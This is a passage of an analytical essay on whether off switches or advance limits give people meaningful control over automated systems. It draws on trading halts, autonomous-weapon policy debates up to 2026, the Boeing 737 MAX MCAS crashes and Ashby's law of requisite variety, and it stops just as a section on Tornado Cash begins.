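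Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, highlighted another of the staff's figures, that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. There is a reason to limit rises as well as falls, since a price can be wrong in either direction, but many of these prices were returning to normal and each pause kept them from getting there. Reggie Browne, who ran fund trading at the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald, complained in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* that traders couldn't value a fund while the stocks inside it were halted, and that repeated halts in the funds themselves then stopped their prices from recovering.

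It is hard to say how much of the damage the halts caused, because they happened where trading was already in the worst shape. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the quarter of funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds whose supply of waiting orders shrank most were five times as likely to pause. The official figures count the halts but don't estimate their cost in dollars, so they can't be compared with Knight's $10 million a minute.

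Disconnecting SMARS would have held up Knight and its customers, whereas halting a fund holds up everyone who wants to trade it, including buyers who would have brought the price back up. The drawback of a stop that needs no diagnosis is that it also stops whatever was working properly.

Automatic halts still seem better than none. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, sudden price reversals were less frequent under the present system than when individual stocks had no halts or limits. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, which suggests that many pauses interrupted a brief shortage of buyers or sellers. But they also found that exchanges had to cancel no fewer trades than under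 the simpler pauses of 2010.

The SEC made the system permanent in 2019. By then the exchanges had also begun to work on how to restart trading after a halt. In a notice in the Federal Register (2015), NYSE Arca proposed new price limits for its reopening auctions. The exchange had had to reopen an unusual number of halted securities on 24 August.

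## Weapons that cannot be recalled: the argument that control can be set in advance

Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than ten years about whether limits set in advance can amount to control over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Once launched, such a weapon may have no working shut-down switch, for example because it travels underwater or the enemy is jamming radio signals.

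Much of this argument uses a phrase that Richard Moyes coined in 2013, when he urged the British government to insist on "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Moyes is the managing partner of Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that takes its name from a treaty article requiring states to check whether their new weapons are lawful. He developed the idea with the researcher Heather Roff. In a 2016 background paper that draws on their joint work, Article 36 derives the demand from two premises:

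1. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

Together they imply that some human control is needed and that it must be substantial. Moyes used "meaningful" to mark that threshold and deliberately left its level for states to negotiate.

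The second premise contradicts the sufficiency claim, since the person has a button and decides whether to press it. The first doesn't support the necessity claim, because a weapon that nobody can recall may still be under some human control. Article 36 treats control as a matter of degree. A user has more control with a predictable weapon and good information about the target area, and less as the weapon operates over a larger area or for longer, because people come and go and the commander's intentions may change. The paper adds that some means of stopping a weapon "may be necessary" if it operates for a long time, which is a much weaker claim than the necessity claim.

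The roboticist Noel Sharkey sorted weapons into five levels according to what the human does. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini later modified the list, roughly as follows:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, but a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises it and can override it or abort the attack.
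5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission, and nobody takes any further part.

Sharkey had described the fifth level as an attack without human involvement. The new wording makes clear that someone acted beforehand, and the dispute is about whether that can be enough for control. Amoroso and Tamburrini want one of the first two levels to be the default, with exceptions only where states agree on them. Anyone who accepts the necessity claim must hold that nobody controls a weapon at level 5, however carefully they planned the mission.

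### Wood's case for limits

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends control at level 5. He begins with weapons already in use. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and a soldier who lays an anti-tank mine doesn't stay beside it to intervene. He thinks soldiers still control these weapons because they know what the weapons can do and choose where and when to use them.

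An autonomous weapon gives its user more choices of this kind. One is the choice of hardware, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The user can also restrict the place and time of the attack and set the conditions for choosing a target, such as which sensors must agree or which markings the weapon must never fire on. Each choice rules out some of the things the weapon might otherwise do. In Wood's view, if the user can reasonably foresee what the weapon might still do, and launches it to bring that about, the attack follows from the user's decision and the weapon is under meaningful human control.

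Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He holds that control requires people only in the policy loop. The user must understand the weapon, however, not just launch it. Wood also excludes weapons that go on learning after launch, because people would no longer have ultimate control over the program. He assumes that users are trying to obey the law.

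Suppose that a commander expects enemy tanks to cross a valley tonight, and that jamming will cut off all radio contact. She has an armed drone with a range of 50 kilometres. It identifies tanks by radar and engine noise but, like a weapon Wood imagines, can't reliably tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. She sets these limits:

- **Area:** a stretch of the valley measuring 2 by 3 kilometres, with no houses.
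- **Duration:** 40 minutes from 2 a.m., after which the drone disarms itself and lands.
- **Target type:** objects with both the radar profile and the engine noise of a tank, and no more than four of them.

Without the first limit, the drone could reach about 7,850 square kilometres. If one civilian machine of the wrong kind is out at that hour for every 200 square kilometres, about 39 are within range. The chance that one is inside the 6 square kilometres of valley at any given moment is about 3%. The commander decides that stopping the tanks justifies that risk.

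The drone destroys three tanks. Nobody chose those three or could have stopped the drone once it was in the air, but it did what she sent it to do. Wood would call it an extension of her will. He would say the same if it had hit a bulldozer, because she knew it might and launched it anyway.

Suppose a second commander launches an identical drone without any limits. Neither commander can recall her drone, so if control were only the power to step in, neither would have any control. Yet it is much more natural to say that the first has more control than the second. A defender of the necessity claim could answer that the first is only more careful, but her care changes what the drone can do, as one would expect control to do.

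Joshua Shepherd's theory of control in *The Shape of Agency* (2021) fits this judgement. Shepherd holds, roughly, that a person has control to the extent that they can repeatedly carry out a plan successfully across a wide and suitably chosen range of circumstances. His theory does not mention a power to stop. To apply it to the drone, we can imagine the same mission on a hundred nights with different weather, traffic and enemy routes. If the drone hit only tanks on 97 of those nights, the commander would have a lot of control, and if it did so on 50, she would have much less.

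The theory also explains why Davidson's climber lacks control, since losing one's nerve is not a reliable way to carry out anything. However, the theory is about people's own behaviour, and extending it to a drone assumes that the commander acts through the drone as a tool.

On this view, a recall switch would still be valuable. A commander who could correct the drone in flight would probably succeed on more of the hundred nights. She would then have more control, but that doesn't mean a commander without a switch has none.

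### Whether some definitions are bans in disguise

Wood complains that some definitions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". If control requires a person to take part in each attack as it happens, no weapon at level 5 can be under control, whatever its user does. Since nearly everybody agrees that weapons must be under control, the definition alone would make all such weapons impermissible. Wood points out that it would also rule out many anti-missile defences that already fire without waiting for a person, and perhaps munitions that scatter several warheads, because nobody oversees each warhead.

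Wood makes the charge against both Human Rights Watch and Article 36, but it fits Human Rights Watch better. In 2016 the group wrote that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and that only a ban could guarantee this. This position is hardly disguised, as Wood partly concedes in a footnote noting that both groups openly call for a ban.

Article 36 accepts that a single attack can involve several strikes on several targets, but it rules out a weapon that moves from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. The commander's strikes on four tanks in one valley over 40 minutes could well count as one attack. A drone that hunted tanks across a whole province for a week could not, unless "attack" were stretched to cover a campaign, as Moyes feared it would be. Wood thinks responsible use requires narrow limits of place and time, so he and Moyes disagree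 more about level 5 in principle than they would about the commander's drone.

### What happens after launch

At 2:15 a family fleeing the fighting drives into the valley on a tractor. A scout tells the commander at 2:20, but the drone has 20 minutes left to fly and she cannot stop it.

Wood replies to such cases that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. He says we never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes we set in motion. He grants that longer delays and distances call for more precautions. But when the commander takes precautions before 2:00, she cannot use what she learns at 2:20. A bullet rarely leaves time to learn anything, but with the drone she knows for 20 minutes that her plan has gone wrong.

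Defenders of the necessity claim can also cite Wood's own words against him. He writes that such weapons may be "utterly outside of human control" during deployment, and that users know they will be "out of their hands". The control he describes seems to be control over the launch, which nobody denied. His example of a man firing blindly into the air has the same weakness. Wood is right that this man controls his gun, though not where the bullets land, but the drone is more like the bullets than the gun, which is still in the man's hand.

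The two sides are probably talking about different times. At 2:20 the commander can't change what the drone is doing, and in that sense she doesn't control it. But what it does still depends on limits she chose so that it would do some things and not others. The necessity claim is right about the power to redirect a system while it runs, but as a claim about every kind of control, it overlooks the difference between the two commanders.

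Another objection is that nobody can set limits against something they haven't thought of. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) notes that the user of such a weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific targets or the exact time and place of each strike. Wood compares the user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing. The soldier can't predict where the fragments will go, and knows there may be civilians inside, but still controls the grenade.

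Setting control in advance works for risks the user has considered. The commander's 3% covers tractors because she thought of them, but it doesn't cover a fault like the one at Knight Capital, where the price cap did not apply to the orders that caused the loss. However, Wood requires users to be able to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do, so by his standard a commander who can't foresee this has no meaningful control. The objection therefore reduces the number of weapons his argument covers, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't show that the argument fails for all of them.

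The law of war raises a further difficulty, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty seems to require a way to call off an attack, and the advocacy group Article 36 concludes that there should be one.

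Wood doesn't discuss this duty, but his comparison with artillery suggests a reply. Nobody can cancel a shell in flight, yet armies don't treat artillery as unlawful. On this view, the duty applies only while someone is able to cancel. But that makes the duty too easy to escape, since an army could buy weapons without a radio link, or even avoid learning anything that would make a mistake "apparent". Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the *choice* of weapon, so a commander with a recallable drone available would need a good reason to send one that can't be recalled. The jamming in the valley might be a good reason, but saving money on radios would not. This supports having a switch wherever one is feasible, but it doesn't show that control is impossible without one.

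### Handing over the decision

Wood calls the commander's drone a "will-extending" system, because she decides what she wants and the machine carries it out. In a "will-offloading" system, the machine reaches a conclusion first and the human defers to it. His main example is software that recommends targets to military analysts. The software can't fire anything, and a person approves every strike, which puts it at level 2 or 3 on Sharkey's scale. But Wood says that analysts who simply accept its recommendations are "not meaningfully controlling anything". So he agrees with Moyes's second premise, and he too rejects the sufficiency claim.

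One could object that the two systems work the same way, because a senior officer sets the parameters for the software just as the commander does for her drone. Wood replies that the commander has to think through the whole situation before launch, including who else might be there. The analysts see the software's output before they have thought about the question, and people tend to trust automated advice and look for evidence that confirms it.

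This difference lies more in how people use the machines than in the machines themselves, as Wood partly accepts when he says that better design and training could make the software less harmful. A tired commander who launched a drone on its factory settings would also be handing over the decision, while an analyst who studied the evidence before looking at the recommendation would not.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, gives real examples of the problem in air defence, where militaries have automated parts of targeting for decades. They include failures of the American Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission and killed both of its crew. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. The soldiers at the battery had about a minute to decide whether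 to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the software. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American navy jet and killed the pilot.

The soldiers could have held their fire, but Bode and Watts argue that operators in this position have an override in name only. To use it properly, they would need to understand how the system identifies targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about what is happening around them, and be able to question its output in the time available. As automation took over more of the work, operators lost much of what they needed to perform the small but essential role they still had.

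The study concentrates on failures, so it can't show how often operators prevented a mistaken shot. But it weakens the idea that moving a weapon from level 5 to level 4 always increases human control. The Patriot soldiers had an override and one minute to think, whereas the imagined commander has no override but might have had all evening. If she used that time well, she plausibly had more control over what her weapon hit than the soldiers had over what theirs hit.

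### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 member states that makes decisions by consensus. One of its protocols already covers a weapon that nobody can recall. Since 1996, it has required anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to be designed so that nearly all of them destroy themselves within 30 days. The protocol relies on this time limit, set in advance, and does not require a remote switch.

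The convention's expert group on autonomous weapons began drafting a new text in 2024. Its members disagreed from early on about the timing of control. In May 2025 the chair asked them whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

A draft from that December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came close to supporting the argument that control can be set in advance. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to be secured partly through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. It also called for states to ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. Because of the "or", a weapon that shut itself down after 40 minutes would have been acceptable even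 if nobody could shut it down sooner. Delegations had provisionally agreed to this wording, which is incompatible with the claim that control requires a general shut-down button.

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, urged states to keep the control measures in the next draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object after a weapon is launched, whereas a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while they are using it and may have stopped being one by the time the weapon arrives. This restriction would therefore reduce the danger of changes after launch without requiring a shut-down switch.

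When the experts met for the last time, from 31 August to 4 September, the draft still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show that delegations were far apart on whether control must continue after launch. Under one proposal, people would have kept the ability to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a missile may be seconds away. Israel's delegate said people could exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it.

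The ICRC's delegate took a position between these, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Wood could accept this, provided that advance limits are one way to control effects. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the United States delegation refused even the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

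The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained before the adoption that a weapon still counts as autonomous if its user specifies only a category of target and lets the weapon choose within it. The commander's drone would therefore count, because she specified tanks in general rather than a particular group she had identified herself.

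The report requires "control and human judgement", which replaced "human judgement and control" in the final week. Israel had asked for the change because the old order might suggest continuous control by a person. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase doesn't require constant direct control and that the report creates no new legal obligations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Austria's complaint at a later meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

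The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. At the end of 2026, governments had agreed under the convention that control and human judgement are needed, but had adopted no binding rule requiring autonomous weapons to have an off switch. The conference asked the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding until the draft is finished.

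## The Boeing 737 MAX: the argument for stricter criteria than a switch

The dispute about the commander in the valley was whether she had control without a switch. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a switch, and on 10 March 2019 they used it within a minute of a program wrongly starting to push their aircraft's nose down. The switch stopped the program, as intended, but three minutes later the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

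It was the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in less than five months, and the same program was active in both. The reason stopping the program wasn't enough has to do with how an airliner holds its nose up. The tail carries a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, which pilots tilt to "trim" the aircraft. A well-trimmed aircraft holds its attitude almost by itself, but if the trim is badly off, the pilots have to pull or push on the control column continuously to keep the nose where they want it. On a 737, pilots can trim with electric thumb switches on the control wheel or by turning a large wheel beside their seats by hand.

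The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle. If that angle is too steep, the wings lose their lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which trimmed the nose down if a sensor showed a steep angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps in. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS ran for about nine seconds unless the pilots stopped it with their thumb switches. Five seconds after they released the switches, it started again if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

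The thumb switches were therefore an override. The pilots also had a shut-down button for the automatic trim, two cut-out switches that disconnected the electric trim motor, but the thumb switches needed that motor too. On the previous generation of 737, one of the cut-out switches disconnected only the automatic trim and left the thumb switches working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both, so the pilots then had to trim with the hand wheel.

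### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty left sensor at about 6:20 a.m. on 29 October 2018. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up with the thumb switches more than twenty times. Shortly before the crash he handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods and couldn't keep up. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

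The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from the Indonesian investigators at KNKT, describes the system as undisclosed. Euronews (2019) reported the investigators' finding that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the evening before, with the same fault. They had not heard of MCAS either. After MCAS trimmed the nose down three times, they moved the cut-out switches, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, so the engineers did not fix the fault and the next crew did not learn what had worked.

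### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the American regulator told airlines about MCAS and referred pilots to the checklist that includes the cut-out switches. Ethiopian Airlines passed this on to its pilots electronically. The captain of flight 302 was 29 and had flown more than 8,000 hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had flown 361 hours in total.

The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) and have been converted to local time. Lower stabilizer figures mean more nose-down trim.

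| Time | What happened | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | Just after lift-off, the left sensor fails and a stall warning starts to shake the captain's control column. | 5.6 |
| 8:39:23 | The crew engage the autopilot at the third attempt. It lowers the nose to reach a false minimum speed. | 4.6 |
| 8:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects. | 4.6 |
| 8:40:00 | The flaps are in, and MCAS trims nose down for nine seconds. | 2.1 |
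| 8:40:14 | The captain trims nose up for two seconds. | 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | MCAS starts again. The captain interrupts it by trimming nose up for nine seconds. | 2.3 |
| 8:40:38 | The crew move the cut-out switches. | 2.3 |
| 8:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down trim, but the stabilizer doesn't move. | 2.3 |
| 8:43:11 | By now the crew have reconnected the electric trim. They trim nose up twice, briefly. | 2.3 |
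| 8:43:21 | MCAS trims nose down for about five seconds. | 1.0 |
| 8:43:44 | The recording ends. | |

The left sensor showed an angle of attack of up to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never showed more than 15.3. The left sensor's false reading also corrupted the speed and altitude on the captain's display. At 8:39 the captain asked, "What's going on?" and got no answer. The first officer suggested the cut-out switches, and the captain agreed at once.

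The stabilizer then stayed where MCAS had left it. The captain repeatedly asked the first officer to pull with him. The nose came up when both men pulled and fell when only one did. Over the next two and a half minutes, the force on the column averaged 94 pounds (43 kilograms). A little over a minute after the cut-out, the first officer tried to trim by hand and reported within seconds that it was "not working".

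The aircraft still climbed after the crew moved the cut-out switches, from 1,500 feet above the airfield to 6,200 feet two and a half minutes later, close to the altitude they had requested from air traffic control. By then the climb had almost stopped. The captain said that the pitch was "not enough" and then "put them up", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click like that of the cut-out switches. Both the crew's thumb switches and MCAS could now move the stabilizer again. In its last seconds the aircraft was pointing more than 40 degrees below the horizon at about 500 knots.

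### What the investigators disagreed about

The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes their probable cause, which begins with "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs caused by the false sensor reading. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, had extracted the flight recorder data for them. It accepted their account of what MCAS did, but objected that their report said too little about the pilots' actions, especially before MCAS first activated.

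The stall warning required the pilots to carry out a memorised procedure, which includes disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. The pilots left the engines at take-off power for most of the flight and didn't reduce it even when the overspeed warning sounded. The BEA argues that the excessive speed and the lack of nose-up trim together made the forces on the column and the hand wheel unmanageable. It also criticises the airline for sending out the information about MCAS without a way to check whether pilots had read or understood it.

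The American investigators at the NTSB (2022) also objected, and took the unusual step of publishing their own comments after finding that the Ethiopians had left them out of the final report. They accepted that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. John Lauber, a former NTSB board member who later worked for Delta and Airbus, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the Ethiopian report should have looked harder at why the crew failed to act effectively.

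The recorded figures give this criticism some support. The captain's nine seconds of nose-up trim reversed about seven seconds of MCAS. At that rate, about eleven more seconds on the thumb switch would have returned the stabilizer to its position before MCAS first moved it. The crew could then have used the cut-out switches while the aircraft was easy to hold. Pilots who flew the scenario in a simulator told investigators that it felt instinctive to keep trimming until the column was light.

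However, they had never had to discover this at 1,500 feet, with a control column that had been shaking since lift-off and a ground-proximity warning sounding. The automatic throttle had also stopped receiving valid commands, and the only sign was a display that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". Arguably, the crew had a way out for less than a minute, and to take it they had to understand much more than where the switch was.

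### Which system the crew controlled

Defenders of the sufficiency claim can rightly say that the crew did control MCAS. Once the crew moved the cut-out switches, the program couldn't move anything, and its third command had no effect. But the crew needed control of the aircraft, and the switches only prevented MCAS from doing more harm without undoing the harm it had already done.

If the system is the aircraft, it had no general shut-down button, and one would have been useless because shutting down an airliner in flight does not make it safe. It is safe only once it has landed, and landing takes several minutes of continuous control. The cut-out switches turned off one part of the aircraft, and the pilots then had to do that part's work themselves.

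Another defence of the switches is that the aircraft climbed while MCAS was disconnected and crashed only after the crew reconnected it. This is the strongest defence, and nobody can be certain what would have happened if they had left MCAS disconnected. But the crew had a reason to reconnect it. They were holding the nose up by force, the hand wheel hadn't worked, and only the electric trim could have relieved them. The switches cut off the electric trim along with MCAS, so the crew couldn't keep MCAS off while using the trim to undo what it had done.

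The pilots could probably still have made the column and the wheel easier to move by reducing power. But their control would then have depended on the throttle and on knowing why it mattered, and the cut-out switch did not provide that knowledge. If a defender of the sufficiency claim counts all of this as part of a "working" override, the claim becomes impossible to refute.

The evening flight to Jakarta also counts against the claim, because that crew had the same kind of switch and the same fault, and they landed. Something else must explain the difference in outcome, such as the aircraft's trim and speed when the crew used the switch.

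Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. An intervention temporarily changes what an automated process does and leaves it able to resume. The driver of a self-parking car might pause it while children walk past, steer round a tree herself, or make the car keep a greater distance from obstacles just this once. The crew of flight 302 would have benefited from a similarly selective control, such as the old cut-out switch that stopped only the automatic trim.

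### Two lists of stricter criteria

If a switch isn't enough, one has to say what else control requires. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system should have. They meant them to help engineers apply Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions to artificial intelligence. MCAS was a much simpler program than they had in mind, but the properties fit it well enough:

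1. **The system keeps to an explicit domain.** Its designers must state the situations in which it can and ought to operate, including the moral limits, and it must stay within them. MCAS had a technical domain, flight at a steep angle, but it couldn't tell whether it was in that domain because it relied on one sensor. The sensor on the other side had the right answer throughout.
2. **People and machine have compatible pictures of the situation.** The Lion Air pilots had no picture of MCAS at all. The Ethiopian pilots had at least been sent a description, but MCAS was acting on a near-stall that was not happening, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude.
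3. **People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires.** The authors hold that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft and responsibility for everyone in it. After the cut-out, they lacked the ability to move the stabilizer.
4. **What the system does is linked to people who are aware of their responsibility.** Investigators could trace the nose-down trim back to a decision to use one sensor. Whether the people who made that decision understood what they were answerable for is a harder question, and not one that accident investigators try to settle.

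The third property comes closest to the argument against the sufficiency claim. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that final authority without proper ability is not enough, and give the example of a driver who can take over an automated car but has lost track of the road, like the driver in Tempe. They also want people to have a reasonable way of overruling the machine, so they don't dismiss switches.

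The second property can't require a correct understanding of the machine, because the crew who landed in Jakarta that evening kept control without knowing what MCAS was. They knew that the trim was moving by itself and that a switch would stop it. As at Knight Capital, stopping the system didn't require a diagnosis. The Ethiopian crew needed to know more because by then stopping the system wasn't enough.

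*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as a person's ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, whether the crew controlled MCAS matters only as far as it affected their chances of achieving their goals. The account has four parts, and the crew of flight 302 did much better on some than on others.

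The crew could set and change goals. They gave up the planned departure route, asked for 14,000 feet, and a little over a minute later asked to return to the airport. These were sensible choices made under great strain.

Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing failed first, on the captain's side of the cockpit. The BEA thinks that neither pilot noticed the messages warning that their speed and altitude readings disagreed, and that they never discussed what was wrong, which also impaired their decisions. They identified the left sensor as the source of a warning only at 8:42:54, less than a minute before the crash.

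The third requirement is variety, meaning enough different responses for the disturbances that arise. Chin and colleagues distinguish the responses a system is capable of from those it will actually use, which helps to explain why the investigators disagreed. The French and American investigators argued, in effect, that the crew had enough responses and did not use them, which better describes the seconds before the cut-out. The Ethiopians argued that MCAS had left the crew without any responses that would work, which better describes the minutes after it.

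The last requirement is that the goals of the parts agree with the goals of the whole. The autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed and MCAS lowered it to avoid a stall, while the pilots wanted to climb. Either program would have served the pilots' goals if the sensor had been right, so the conflict came from the sensing failure rather than from bad goals. The four requirements may therefore not really be separate, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that they overlap.

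### Counting responses

Daniel Dennett offered a shorter definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants. By this test, a person with a light switch controls a lamp, whose only normal states are on and off. A rider with an emergency stop button doesn't fully control an escalator, because the button can stop it but can't make it go up. In Dennett's sense, an off switch alone gives control only of things that are either on or off.

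The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had already shown how to calculate what a limited set of responses can achieve in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct states something can be in, concerns an operator who answers each disturbance with one of a fixed set of responses. It assumes that different disturbances met by the same response always lead to different outcomes. If there are D disturbances and R responses, at least D ÷ R different outcomes remain, however the operator chooses.

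Suppose there are eight kinds of disturbance and the operator has only a switch with two positions. The letters in this table stand for outcomes, and no letter appears twice in a column:

| Disturbance | Switch on | Switch off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

The operator can reduce the possible outcomes to four, a to d, by leaving the switch on for disturbances 1 to 4 and turning it off for 5 to 8. No other policy leaves fewer, because at least four of the eight disturbances must share a switch position, and those four all lead to different outcomes. If only outcome a is acceptable, the operator can get it in two cases out of eight. Getting it every time would take eight responses.

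The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which is false for many machines. An escalator can catch a scarf, a shoe or a child's fingers. Pressing stop deals with all of these by bringing the escalator to a standstill, so a switch with two positions is enough. In Ashby's terms, a machine has a safe state if one response leads to the same acceptable outcome whatever has gone wrong. His law shows that off switches are powerful where there is a safe state to switch to, and much weaker where there isn't.

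Using the cut-out switches did not reliably put the aircraft in a safe state. The result depended on the trim and speed at that moment, so one crew landed after using them while another struggled to climb. The pilots also had other possible responses, and the BEA's criticisms mostly concern the ones they didn't use.

By Ashby's arithmetic, an operator can also gain control in two ways, by having more responses or by facing fewer disturbances. After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, in the United States until November 2020, and Boeing's redesign mostly reduced the disturbances. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. These are mostly limits set in advance, and they gave pilots more control over the aircraft than a second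 cut-out switch would have.

### Whether the criteria ask too much

One objection to criteria like these is that nobody meets them. If control requires a response to every possible disturbance, no pilot has ever controlled an aircraft, because more disturbances can occur than anyone has responses for. Chin and colleagues grant that absolute control is impossible. No one can be certain of reaching a goal, no control loop is free of faults, and anyone who works through other people gives up some power to them. An impossible standard would also help people avoid blame, because they could always truthfully say that the system was out of their control.

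The usual answer is that control comes in degrees. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that whether a machine stays within its proper domain is "not a binary check". Shepherd's theory also fits this answer, because it measures control by how reliably a person's plan succeeds across varied circumstances. The crew of flight 302 had a lot of control at lift-off, less once MCAS had moved the stabilizer, and very little by the end. The criteria then serve to compare situations, and none has to be met perfectly.

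This answer also allows defenders of switches to claim that a switch usually gives a person more control than they would have without it. There are exceptions, since moving the cut-out switches gave the crew more control over MCAS but less over the stabilizer.

Treating control as a matter of degree doesn't settle whether an aircraft should be allowed to fly. A regulator has to answer yes or no, so it must draw a line somewhere. Chin and colleagues let the people who set a goal, and the context, determine how reliably they must achieve it. That is reasonable for someone planning a holiday, but much less so for a manufacturer, which could count itself in control by accepting a failure rate that its passengers would not.

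The answer also depends on whose control is being measured, and when. Boeing's engineers had no switch to press and could do nothing for flight 302 after takeoff. But months or years earlier, people at the company had decided how many sensors MCAS would read, how often it could reactivate and what the cut-out switches would disconnect. Those decisions gave them a good deal of control over what the crew would face.

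## Tornado Cash: giving up the switch and then disclaiming control

Unlike Boeing's engineers, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments, could originally change their program while people were using it. They deliberately gave up that ability in May 2020. When thieves later laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through the program, the developers could truthfully say they had no way to stop it.

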